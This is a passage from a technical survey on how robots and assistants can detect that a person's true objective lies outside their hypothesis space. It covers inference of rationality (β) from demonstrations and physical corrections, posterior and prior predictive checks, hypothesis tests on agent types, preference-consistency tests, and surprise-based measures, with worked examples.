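When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, β peaked at only about 1 because two people had passed too close to the laptop, yet the robot's posterior on θ put more probability on the correct weighting. Both can happen because the posterior on θ depends on how much better one candidate explains the demonstrations than the others do, while β depends on how closely the demonstrations follow that candidate. A dozen slightly careless demonstrations can therefore identify an objective and also show that people pursue it imperfectly.

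They also show that the threshold ε is hard to set. Any ε above 1 could have caused a false alarm for a feature the robot already had. A designer could easily make this mistake by choosing ε from flawless simulated demonstrations, since those reach the top of the range.

In the other test, participants had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. Its belief stayed spread almost evenly over all 19 weightings, and it put most of the probability on the lowest values of β. Combining the 12 demonstrations moved even more probability to the lowest value. In the ten-step walk with β fixed, by contrast, more evidence made the assistant more confident in a wrong goal.

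In a short summary of the work, *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, Bobu (2020) writes that β was always low when the feature was missing. The full paper's results are more mixed. Some demonstrations that avoided the body received high confidence because they also happened to avoid the laptop, and people found one known feature hard to demonstrate. The two clear cases show that, for a dozen people and three features, the method can distinguish a known preference from a missing one when the preferences lead to visibly different paths.

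### Estimating confidence from a single push

A correction leaves much less time for calculation than a demonstration, because the arm is already moving when the person pushes it and has to replan while they are still there. Updating a joint belief over θ and β is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues derived a formula that estimates β from the push alone.

The robot first estimates what the person wants the trajectory to look like. It takes its planned trajectory and bends it smoothly in the direction of the push. The bent trajectory has certain feature values, Φ_D. The robot then assumes that people care about two things, the resulting trajectory and their own effort:

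cost of a push u = θ·Φ_D + λ‖u‖²

Here ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push, measured as turning forces at the joints, and λ is the weight on effort.

The next assumption makes the problem manageable. Bobu and colleagues suppose that the person first decides which feature values they want and then chooses a push that achieves them. The robot therefore compares the actual push only with other pushes that have the same effect on the known features. For all of these, the term θ·Φ_D is the same, so it cancels:

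P(u | Φ_D, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖v‖²) dv

The integral runs over all pushes v with the same effect. Because θ no longer appears, the robot can estimate β without knowing what the person wants.

The integral is still hard to compute exactly. Let u* be the smallest push with the same effect. A standard shortcut, the Laplace approximation, treats the function inside the integral as a bell curve centred on u*. In each of the k dimensions of the push, the width of this curve is proportional to 1/√β, so the integral is proportional to β^(−k/2) exp(−βλ‖u*‖²). Taking logarithms gives

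log P = −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

The best β is where the slope of this expression is zero:

−λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + k/(2β) = 0

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The hat marks an estimate. The difference in the denominator is the effort the person seems to have wasted. If someone who wants the arm lower pushes straight down, they waste almost no effort and β̂ is high. The woman in the first section pushed the arm away from her body, which also changed its distance from the table. A much smaller push could have produced the same change in table distance, so β̂ for that feature is low, and the robot has reason to doubt that she was thinking about the table.

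For an arm with seven joints, k = 7. The table sets λ = 1.

| Squared effort of the push | Squared effort of the smallest equivalent push | β̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

The first two rows show the intended behaviour. The last two show a weakness in β̂, which depends on the amount of wasted effort, not the proportion. A strong push that is 90% efficient gets a lower score than a moderate one that is 10% efficient, and a feeble push gets a high score even though 90% of it is wasted. An annoyed person who shoves the robot in exactly the right direction may seem to want something the robot has no feature for.

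People also tend to change several features at once without meaning to, so Bobu and colleagues calculate β̂ separately for each known feature. This causes a problem when someone changes two features deliberately. Suppose the directions "down" and "away from the laptop" are at right angles, and someone pushes diagonally because they want both. If the squared effort is 10, only 5 goes toward each feature, and β̂ is 0.7 for both.

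Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe the more general problem that one correction can have several explanations. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop can also move it away from the table edge, lengthen its path and change its posture, and the person may have pushed it for any of these reasons. Ngui and colleagues suggest letting people move the objects instead while the robot's motion stays the same, so that only the moved object can explain the edit.

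The formula also assumes that people save effort. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* that nobody had tested whether people trade precision against effort when they correct a robot. In their study, 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and more precise corrections tended to involve more effort.

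That supports the idea that precision takes effort, but the relationship's strength varied with the robot's behaviour. When the robot was incompetent, the relationship was weaker if the arm exaggerated its movements to reveal its target than if it took the shortest route. People also made unnecessary corrections, particularly to a highly competent robot. These corrections may not be caused by a feature missing from the robot's hypothesis space.

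### How much to learn from a push

Once it has β̂, the robot could apply a threshold and ignore any push below it. Bobu and colleagues instead reduce the amount that the robot learns. They introduce a variable E, which is 1 if the known features explain the push and 0 if they do not. (The 2018 version speaks of "relevant" and "irrelevant" corrections.)

To connect β̂ with E, the researchers collected pushes from people they had told what to correct, so they knew whether the robot's features explained each push. They then fitted one curve to the β̂ values from explained pushes and another to those from unexplained pushes. If a given β̂ is four times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones, and the robot starts with even odds, the probability that the features explain the push is 0.2.

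The robot then changes its weights according to this rule:

new θ̂ = θ̂ − α w (Φ_D − Φ_R)

Φ_R contains the feature values of the robot's current plan, and α sets the size of a full update. The factor w, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the features explain the push:

w = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

Γ₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) exp(−θ·(Φ_D − Φ_R))

Γ₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) (ν/π)^(k/2) exp(−ν‖Φ_D − Φ_R‖²)

Γ₁ is large if the push is efficient and the change in features lowers the cost. Γ₀ treats the change as random scatter around the current plan, and ν sets how narrow the scatter is. Because Γ₁ depends on the new weights θ, which the rule is meant to compute, the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

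Suppose a push lowers the total distance from the table by 2, and α = 0.1. The weight on table distance rises by 0.2 if w = 1, but by only 0.02 if w = 0.1. Earlier methods, including the one Bobu and colleagues used for comparison, always learn as if w were 1. The new rule slows mistaken learning but doesn't stop it, since ten pushes with w = 0.1 have about the same effect as one full update. A person who keeps pushing for something the robot has no feature for could still change its behaviour in unwanted ways.

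The method also needs careful tuning, mainly of ν. λ matters little as long as the robot uses the same value as in the calibration, because it rescales every β̂ equally. If ν is close to zero, the scatter is so wide that Γ₀ vanishes, and if ν is very large, the scatter is so narrow that any real change rules out Γ₀. In both cases w approaches 1, and the robot learns from everything. Bobu and colleagues set ν using their recorded pushes and say they cannot yet automate this step.

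### The test on recorded pushes

The calibration data came from another 12 people. In each run, a person pushed the arm once as it carried a cup, to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm didn't learn during these runs. Bobu and colleagues later computed β̂ for each push under different sets of known features, so the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another.

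β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes gave values close to zero, while explained ones had a higher average and a wide range, because some people corrected the arm more efficiently than others. The unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from all of them would have learned things that nobody intended.

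The low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference in averages, but β̂ may still sort individual pushes poorly. Based on the F statistic, the difference between explained and unexplained pushes accounts for only about 2% of the variation that the test compares. This may understate how useful β̂ is, since efficient pushes can produce extremely high values that inflate the variation, but Bobu and colleagues give no error rate for single pushes. The 521 in brackets also overstates the amount of independent data, as all the values come from 12 people and the same pushes recur under different feature sets.

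### Twelve people correct a learning robot

For the main experiment, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30 who had never used this robot. Ten had a technical background. In two tasks the robot arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other.

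Participants first saw the faulty trajectory and then the one they should teach. After a practice round, they corrected the robot in two recorded rounds, filled in a survey and repeated the task with the other learning method. One method always made the full update and the other scaled it by w. Participants didn't know how either worked. When the feature was missing, they were also told to correct any new faults.

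The researchers measured *regret*, defined here as the difference in feature values between the desired trajectory and the robot's actual one. They also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is large if the weights swing back and forth.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with inferred β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
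| Distance moved by the weights | Shorter with inferred β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

One example shows where the difference came from. The robot had a feature for distance from the table, and the person repeatedly turned the cup upright. With the full update, the robot treated each correction as evidence about the preferred distance from the table, and its path became jerky. When the robot inferred β, its estimate β̂ was low and the path stayed smooth. The robot did not learn to hold the cup upright in either case, because it had no feature for the cup's angle.

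Participants noticed the reduction in side effects. They rated the inferred-β method better on a group of questions about unintended learning, such as whether they had to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of how well the robot completed the task (p = 0.348) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly between methods. These ratings fit the measurements, in which the method reduced side effects but couldn't learn the preference missing from its hypothesis space.

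Bobu and colleagues conclude that inferring β is not inferior when the robot has the right feature, but their experiment is too small to establish that. They found no sign of a difference (p = 0.9991), but with only 12 people they could have missed a modest loss. Showing non-inferiority also requires a test against a stated margin.

The calibration also gave the method an advantage it would not have in a home. The recorded pushes included corrections to table distance and cup angle, the two features the robot lacked in the main experiment. The robot had therefore already received examples of how people push when they care about these two things and it has no feature for them. In a home, the missing feature would be one nobody had thought of, so there would be no calibration data for it. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that the tasks were simple, with one arm, one cup and a handful of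 features.

### Confidence in each feature, and spoken corrections

A single β shows that a person's behaviour fits the candidate objectives badly, but not which part of the behaviour is responsible. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own β. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might keep the cup upright every time but pay little attention to its distance from a laptop. β would then be high for the cup's angle and low for its distance from the laptop.

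This brings back the problem that the fixed length of θ had solved. Each feature now affects behaviour through the product of its own β and weight. If the laptop's product is close to zero, the person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have neglected it while concentrating on the cup. No rule about the overall length of θ can separate these explanations.

Merker and colleagues therefore look for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next. They simulate people who attend to a feature and people who ignore it, and compare the variation in the real demonstrations with both. If a feature looks neglected, the robot asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. In their simulations, this recovered the person's objective faster than asking about random features. In their 12-person experiment, the robot always named the right feature, so the experiment tested the value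 of asking but not the robot's ability to detect neglected features.

Their method can find a neglected feature only if it is already on the robot's list, because the robot cannot measure how much a feature varies without computing it. The same limit applies to *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which uses this detection method to choose which pairs of trajectories a person should compare.

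Spoken corrections offer another way to detect a missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that a person can correct by saying, for example, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model receives the correction and the list of known features, and outputs yes or no for whether the list covers the correction. If it does not, the model proposes a new feature and writes the code to compute it.

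This avoids much of the ambiguity of a push because the sentence names the laptop. It also works for features missing from all the calibration data. But the judgement comes from the language model's general knowledge, not from comparing likelihoods, so the robot gets only a yes or no instead of the degree of confidence that β̂ provides. FLEX also requires the person to notice the problem and describe it, while β̂ can be estimated from the push alone.

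## Checking a model of a person against the whole record of behaviour

Inferring β compares the assistant's candidates only with random behaviour, but people can depart from every candidate without behaving randomly. Suppose the walker in the earlier examples takes 14 steps towards A and then six stray steps, two in each of the other directions. These totals are exactly what the model for A predicts for twenty steps. An assistant that infers β without discounting old evidence ends up 99.97% sure that β = 1, although the person seems to have given up on A near the end.

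A *predictive check* can detect that a person's true objective lies outside the assistant's hypothesis space. The assistant simulates records of behaviour from its own model and sees whether the real record would look unusual among them. The check doesn't require a rival explanation, so it can provide evidence against every candidate objective at once.

### Estimation and criticism

The idea goes back to the statistician George Box, who divided inference into two jobs in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). *Estimation* takes a model as given and works out its unknown quantities. *Criticism* asks whether the data could plausibly have come from that model at all. Each job uses one factor of the model:

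P(D, θ) = P(θ | D) × P(D)

The posterior serves for estimation. P(D), the denominator of Bayes' rule, serves for criticism.

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example of three models with posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If a fourth model that nobody has thought of is a thousand times more probable than these three together, including it would cut the third model's probability to about 0.001.

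Box compares P(D) with the probabilities of the other records that the model could have produced. His check adds up the probabilities of all records no more probable than the real one. In his example, an investigator runs ten trials and expects a success rate of around 0.2. The total is 0.42 for three successes, which is no cause for concern, but only 0.0013 for eight. Bayes' rule would still return a posterior after eight successes, centred on a rate of 0.4, which neither the investigator's expectation nor the data support.

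### Simulating the behaviour that the model expects

Box's check simulates from the prior. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued more generally that Bayesians should add such calculations to their tools, and he gave the version that simulates from the posterior its formal definition. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, describe how to carry it out. For an assistant, the steps are:

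1. Draw a candidate θ from the posterior.
2. Simulate a record of the same length as the real one, as if the person had objective θ.
3. Compute a *test quantity* T, such as the number of steps in some direction, for the simulated record.
4. Repeat many times, and find the proportion of simulated records in which T is at least as large as in the real one.

This proportion is the *posterior predictive p-value*. A value close to zero means that the model rarely produces behaviour as extreme as the person's. If T also depends on θ, the assistant recomputes it for the real record with each draw.

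Suppose the walker takes ten steps, six towards A and four towards C. The posterior on A is practically 1, so almost every simulated walk has A as its goal, and each step in it goes towards C with probability 0.10. The probability of four or more such steps is

1 − Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.013

where the sum runs from k = 0 to 3 and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of ten. About 13 simulated walks in a thousand would contain as many steps towards C. If all ten steps go towards C, the p-value is one in ten billion, whereas the posterior alone gave A a probability of 0.999.

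A *prior predictive check* follows the same steps but draws θ from the prior, so it tests the prior as well. Suppose the assistant gives A a prior of only 0.01 and B 0.99, and the person takes seven of ten steps towards A. Very few walks simulated from the prior have that many steps towards A, and the p-value is 0.0065. When the walks are simulated from the posterior, which has moved to A, the p-value is 0.65. A prior check can therefore raise an alarm when the person's goal is in the hypothesis space but the assistant considered it unlikely. Gelman and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the posterior check treats the prior as an outdated first guess, while the prior check treats it as a true description of the population.

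### What each test quantity can reveal

A check can only find faults that change its test quantity. The table gives p-values for three test quantities on each of two walks. In the first walk, the four steps towards C are scattered among the six towards A. The second is the twenty-step walk from the start of this section.

| Test quantity | 6 steps to A, 4 to C, scattered | 14 steps to A, then 6 stray steps |
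|---|---|---|
| Number of stray steps in any direction | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Number of steps towards C | 0.013 | 0.61 |
| Longest run of stray steps | 0.97 | 0.008 |

The total number of stray steps reveals neither fault, and each of the other two quantities reveals only one. An assistant that doesn't know where C lies would also have to count the steps in each of the three stray directions. The chance that at least one of these counts reaches four is 0.038, compared with 0.013 for a single direction.

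Gelman and colleagues recommend choosing test quantities according to what the model is for. In one case they cite, statisticians were estimating a population's total from a sample. Some reasonable-looking models reproduced the sample total poorly and gave poor estimates of the population total, but could estimate the median very well. By the same reasoning, a robot that opens doors should check its model against how people approach doors, even if the model predicts the rest of their route badly.

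They also see no need to correct for using many test quantities, because they want to describe a model's faults, not decide whether it is true. That is reasonable for a statistician who looks at every result. But an assistant that stops whenever any one of twenty independent checks fails at a 1% threshold would stop in 18% of cases even if its model were perfect.

Unlike some statisticians, Gelman and colleagues argue that someone can reject a model without having a better one, just as a shopper can refuse a defective product even if the shop has no other. Their argument is even stronger for an assistant, which can stop or ask for help without knowing what the person wants.

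### Using the same record twice

A posterior check fits the model to a record and tests it on that same record. This double use of the data, which Bayarri and Berger (2000) criticise in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, can make a check worthless. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how often the person steps towards C. It starts with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and learns the rate from the ten steps it wants to check. If all ten go towards C, the posterior favours rates near 1, and the p-value, which is the probability that all ten steps of a simulated walk also go towards C, is 11/21, or 0.52. Records with fewer steps towards C have higher p-values, so no record can fail the check.

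An ordinary p-value falls below 0.05 5% of the time when the model is true. A *conservative* p-value does so less often, so it is also less likely to reveal a false model. In *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) argue that a p-value of unknown distribution is as hard to interpret as a temperature of 30 degrees with no scale given. They proved that posterior predictive p-values remain conservative even in large samples if the average of the test quantity depends on the unknown parameters. In some of their examples, the check was at most a hundredth as efficient as a good classical test.

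Posterior predictive p-values are not always conservative. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows that the false alarm rate can reach twice the nominal rate, so a 1% threshold may produce false alarms in 2% of cases.

Bayarri and Berger's main remedy is to remove the test quantity's contribution from the posterior before simulating:

partial posterior ∝ P(D | θ) P(θ) / P(T | θ)

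In the example, the record's only information about the rate is the number of steps towards C. Without that number, only the prior is left, and the p-value for ten out of ten falls from 0.52 to 1/11, or about 0.09. Their second proposal estimates θ from a summary of the data chosen to overlap as little as possible with T. Robins and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, both p-values have the right distribution in large samples, but noted that both can be hard to compute.

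Hjort and colleagues (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, keep the ordinary check and calibrate its result. They simulate many records from the model, compute a p-value for each and rank the real record's p-value among them. This also gives 0.09 in the example, but it requires a simulation within a simulation. According to *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026), work from 2024 argued that calibration may not make the check any better at finding faults. That work proposed fitting the model to one part of the data and checking it on the rest. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) also splits the data, and finds that earlier methods could not be well calibrated, fast and widely applicable all at once. A drawback of splitting for an assistant is that it turns a short record into two even shorter ones.

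Using the same record to fit and check the model hardly matters for an assistant with a short list of goals and a fixed β, since the record can only shift belief between predictions fixed beforehand. It matters more if the assistant also fits β or the weights on features. Suppose ten steps include four towards C and two in each other direction. The check on steps towards C gives 0.013 with β fixed at 1, but 0.22 with β inferred, because the posterior moves to random stepping. An assistant that both infers β and runs the predictive check should therefore treat a low β as a warning even if the check passes.

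### Testing a hypothesis about someone who reacts

People react to what an assistant does, so their actions are rarely the independent draws from one distribution that many statistical checks assume. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a check designed for this situation. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) includes it in a wider study of agents that hold beliefs over a set of *types*. A type is a complete hypothesis about how another agent behaves. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.

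Like a goal, a type can have a high posterior probability and still be false, so Albrecht and colleagues test the type itself. In their example, the other agent chooses among three actions at each of five steps.

| Step | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 |
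| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |

The hypothesis allowed every action that the agent took, so nothing here refutes it outright. To measure how well it fits, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use three *score functions*:

- z₁ divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the likeliest action, and averages the result over all steps.
- z₂ measures how close the probability of the action taken is to that of an action drawn from the hypothesis, again averaged over all steps.
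- z₃ measures the overlap between how often the agent took each action and how often the hypothesis predicted it on average.

In the table, z₁ is 0.47. If the hypothesis were true, z₁ would average 0.81 and would be 0.47 or lower with a probability of about 0.003. The other score, z₃, is 0.82 out of a possible 1, which is not unusual for five steps. Overall, the agent took each action about as often as predicted, but not at the predicted times.

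The test then turns the scores into a decision. At each step of the real history, the assistant draws an action from the hypothesis, which gives it an artificial record â to set beside the real record a. The test statistic is

T = (1/t) Σ [ z(first τ actions of a) − z(first τ actions of â) ]

where the sum runs from τ = 1 to the current step t. With several score functions, the assistant averages their differences. To learn how large T should be if the hypothesis is true, it draws N further artificial records and compares each of them with â in the same way. It fits a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the N results, and refits it as the interaction goes on. If the real T lies far out in this distribution, the assistant rejects the hypothesis. The hypothesis can be a single type or the average of all types weighted by the posterior, so the same test can count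 against a whole hypothesis space.

Because T averages over every initial stretch of the record, early actions count towards z₁ and z₂ more times than late ones. After 100 steps, the last 50 carry only about 16% of the weight, so the test would be slow to detect that someone had changed their goal halfway. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy calculate the p-value by dividing the height of the fitted curve at T by its height at the peak, which is easier to compute than the usual area under the tail. For a symmetric bell curve, their threshold of 0.01 corresponds to an ordinary p-value of about 0.0024, so at any one step the test is less likely to reject than the threshold suggests.

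In their first experiment, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each between agents whose action probabilities changed randomly from step to step. The hypothesis being tested was true in half the interactions and false in the rest. They measured accuracy as the percentage of steps at which the test was correct. With N = 50, accuracy was often close to 100%, whether the agents had 2, 10 or 20 actions. Even with N = 10 it averaged 90%, and raising N from 50 to 100 barely improved it. One update took less than 10 milliseconds.

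Unlike the other scores, z₃ rarely exposed a false hypothesis when used alone, because over thousands of steps any two such agents take each action about equally often. Adding z₁ solved the problem. Adding z₂ also helped, but the test then needed much more evidence when there were many actions.

These accuracy figures are weak evidence about short interactions with people. A test that needs 500 steps to reject a false hypothesis and is right from then on scores 95% over 10,000 steps, but someone crossing a room takes perhaps twenty steps. The false hypotheses were also drawn at random. If the person's true goal is missing from the hypothesis space, an assistant would be testing whichever candidate fits best, which should be harder to reject than a random one. An assistant that checks the test after every step also needs protection against accumulating false alarms, which the next section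 covers.

The second experiment used agents that adapt to each other, in 78 simple games with two actions per player. The test usually accepted true hypotheses, but its accuracy on false ones was mixed, whichever scores it used. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this to the test being passive, meaning that it uses whatever evidence the interaction happens to produce. Some agents followed decision trees that branch according to the other player's past moves. If a hypothesis is wrong only about branches that the other player's moves never reach, the test cannot detect the error, however much data it collects.

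Accuracy improved considerably when the observing agent acted at random, especially for decision trees, but it stayed fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks often behaved almost identically. A household robot can't act at random to see what people do. But if it always hands over a cup with the handle to the left, it will never find out what the person would have done if the handle had been on the right.

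### Checks on choices

Many assistants learn from choices instead of movements. A shopping assistant sees what someone buys, and developers of language models ask people which of two answers is better. Economists can check, without a list of candidate objectives, whether *any* utility function (a score for each possible basket of goods) could explain a person's purchases.

If someone buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, they reveal that they like the first at least as much, and that they strictly prefer it if the other would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases fits some utility function in which more is better exactly when these comparisons never form a loop containing a strict preference.

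Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and someone buys two apples and four loaves for £10. A week later apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and they buy four apples and two loaves, again for £10. Each week, the other basket would have cost £8. The person therefore strictly preferred each basket to the other, and no utility function of apples and bread explains both purchases.

Since nobody shops perfectly, economists also measure how serious a violation is. The test can be relaxed by counting a basket as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. Afriat's *cost-efficiency index* is the largest e for which the loop disappears. An index of 1 means perfect consistency. Here it is 0.8, which one can read as a waste of up to 20% of the budget.

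The test can be very weak. With these prices and budgets, someone who spent all their money on a random mix each week would pass eight times out of nine. A pass also doesn't show that the person's objective is in Θ, because someone with stable tastes that the assistant never considered can have an index of 1. A failure rules out every objective that depends only on apples and bread, unless the person made a mistake. But it doesn't show which purchase was the odd one, whether the person's tastes changed, or whether they had guests in the second week who dislike bread.

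For pairwise judgements, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, the Boltzmann model for two options:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

The model gives each option a single score u, so the odds must multiply along a chain of preferences. If people prefer X to Y with odds of 3 to 1, and Y to Z with the same odds, they should prefer X to Z with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A *goodness-of-fit test* finds the scores that best fit the real counts and measures how far those counts lie from the counts they predict. Suppose 100 people judge each pair, and 75 prefer X to Y, 75 prefer Y to Z, but only 60 prefer X to Z. The best scores predict 62, 62 and 73. If the model were true, a misfit this large would occur about twice in a million cases.

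This rules out every set of scores, but the misfit is spread over all three pairs, so it doesn't identify a faulty pair. The test also requires the comparisons to form loops, because some set of scores would always fit the first two pairs perfectly.

An assistant can learn more by comparing free scores, which are fitted to each option separately, with scores computed from its known features. If two robot trajectories have identical known features, any objective built from those features predicts that people will split evenly between them. If 80 of 100 people prefer one trajectory, free scores can easily fit that preference, but feature-based scores can't. This is good evidence that the features omit something people care about, though it doesn't show what.

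Both tests can miss disagreement between people. If half of the raters always prefer X and half always prefer Y, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly by giving the two options equal scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's judgements but is missing from the preference model's input. One example is whether a rater was judging answers by helpfulness or by harmlessness.

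The paper proposes a method that learns a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. An answer that explains how to pick a lock might score high with raters who value helpfulness and low with those who worry about harm, so its distribution would be wide. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign of hidden context and train a system to avoid answers that some raters would score very low. The paper connects hidden context to jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safety training.

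A wide distribution doesn't identify the missing context, and careless rating might widen it too. The paper leaves open when the method estimates the distributions accurately. The method also depends on disagreement between judgements, so the distribution can stay narrow if something outside the model's input influences every judgement of an answer in the same way.

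## Watching surprise as the interaction unfolds

A predictive check usually examines a complete record, but an assistant often has to act while the person is still moving. After each action, it can compute the *surprise*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability its model gave that action. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) calls this quantity Shannon surprise to distinguish it from other measures of the same name. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. In the four-direction example, someone heading for A steps towards it with probability 0.70, which gives a surprise of 0.36 nats. A step in any other direction has probability 0.10 and a surprise of 2.30 nats.

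### Surprise against expected surprise

A high surprise isn't a warning in itself. If the assistant's model is random stepping, every step has a surprise of 1.39 nats, exactly as the model predicts. The assistant should instead compare the surprise with its average value if the model were right, which is the model's *entropy*:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

If the person is heading for A, the expected surprise is 0.94 nats a step, while a person walking to C produces 2.30. One such step is only weak evidence against A, because three steps in ten would be just as surprising if the person were heading there. After ten steps, the total is 23.0 nats, which is nearly five standard deviations above the 9.4 expected for A (the standard deviation is 2.8).

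This comparison ignores the direction of stray steps, because they are all equally surprising under the model for A and the total depends only on how many there are. The previous section's walk of six steps towards A and four towards C produces 11.4 nats, which is within the normal range, although the check on steps towards C gave a p-value of 0.013. In general, two actions with the same value under a Boltzmann model are equally surprising, so surprise can't reveal that the person prefers one of them.

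Surprise can also be too low. Twenty steps straight towards A produce 7.1 nats of surprise instead of the expected 18.8, because the model predicts about six stray steps and the person takes none. The model has the right goal but too low a β. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) criticises the common measures for being one-sided and for considering only one observation at a time.

### When beliefs stop moving

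*Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation moves the assistant's beliefs. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) credits it to Itti and Baldi and defines it as K(old belief, new belief), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the beliefs before and after the observation.

The table compares the two measures for an assistant that starts with equal belief in A and B. The assistant averages the predictions under both goals, so its expected surprise changes slightly as its beliefs change.

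| Step | Surprise | Expected surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, towards C | 2.59 | 1.11 | 0.059 |
| Fifth step, towards C | 2.33 | 1.01 | 0.011 |
| Tenth step, towards C | 2.30 | 0.94 | 0.0004 |
| First step, towards A instead | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0.70 |

Bayesian surprise is largest in the last row, where the model is working well and the assistant has just learned which goal the person wants. On the walk to C, it falls almost to zero even though both candidate goals keep failing to predict the person's steps. *Mutual Information Surprise* calls this "increasing posterior stubbornness", meaning that observations change the assistant's beliefs less as it becomes more certain. If steps towards C were equally probable under A and B, Bayesian surprise would be zero from the start.

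*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* also describes *Bayes factor surprise*, which is high when an observation is more probable under the initial belief than under the current one. It works well when a person switches between known goals. Once the assistant is sure of A, a step towards B is 4.75 times as probable under the initial belief as under the current one. But for a step towards C the ratio is only 0.75, so this measure also fails to detect the missing goal.

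### Measuring wasted effort

Goal recognisers often work with the costs of plans instead of action probabilities. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, propose a *rationality measure* for such systems:

RM = max over goals g of [ cost of the cheapest plan for g / cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes everything observed ]

The measure is 1 if the person's behaviour so far is optimal for at least one possible goal, and it falls when their actions waste effort for every possible goal. Masters and Sardina describe a cook whose possible goals are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup. Peeling potatoes wastes effort if the goal is fried eggs or chicken soup, but not if it is boiled potatoes. Heating the oven is useless for all three, so it lowers the measure.

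They developed it because they found a fault in Ramírez and Geffner's widely used recogniser. They considered an agent on a grid that walks towards one of three goals, then keeps looping back to the same point. The table gives the probability of the leading goal.

| Visit to the point | Ramírez and Geffner's formula, β = 0.1 | Masters and Sardina's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.984 |
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.575 |
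| 3 | 0.479 | 0.430 |
| 10 | 0.482 | 0.338 |

The older formula assigns the best goal a higher probability with every pointless loop. It scores each goal as 1/(1 + a), where a grows exponentially with the wasted cost, then rescales the scores to sum to one. The added 1 reduces the best goal's score proportionally more than the others', but it matters less as the loops make every a larger, so the best goal's share rises. Masters and Sardina proved that this happens whenever behaviour becomes worse by the same amount for all goals.

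Their own formula drops the 1 and sets β to RM raised to a chosen power. With a power of 2, β falls from 1 to 0.005 by the tenth visit, and the three goals become almost equally probable. This has much the same effect as inferring β by Bayes' rule.

The measure depends heavily on how far away the goals are at the start. Suppose the walker takes ten steps towards C, and each step takes them one step further from A and B. If A and B both started 20 steps away, RM falls to 0.5, but if they started 200 steps away, it falls only to 0.91. RM can also fall when the right goal is on the list. Elhadad and colleagues point out that people often leave the shortest path for consistent reasons, such as avoiding turns or following familiar landmarks.

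Masters and Sardina suggest that a low RM could flag deception or the need for human surveillance, but their evidence consists of proofs and small worked examples. They give no way to choose a threshold with a known rate of false alarms.

### Looking again after every step

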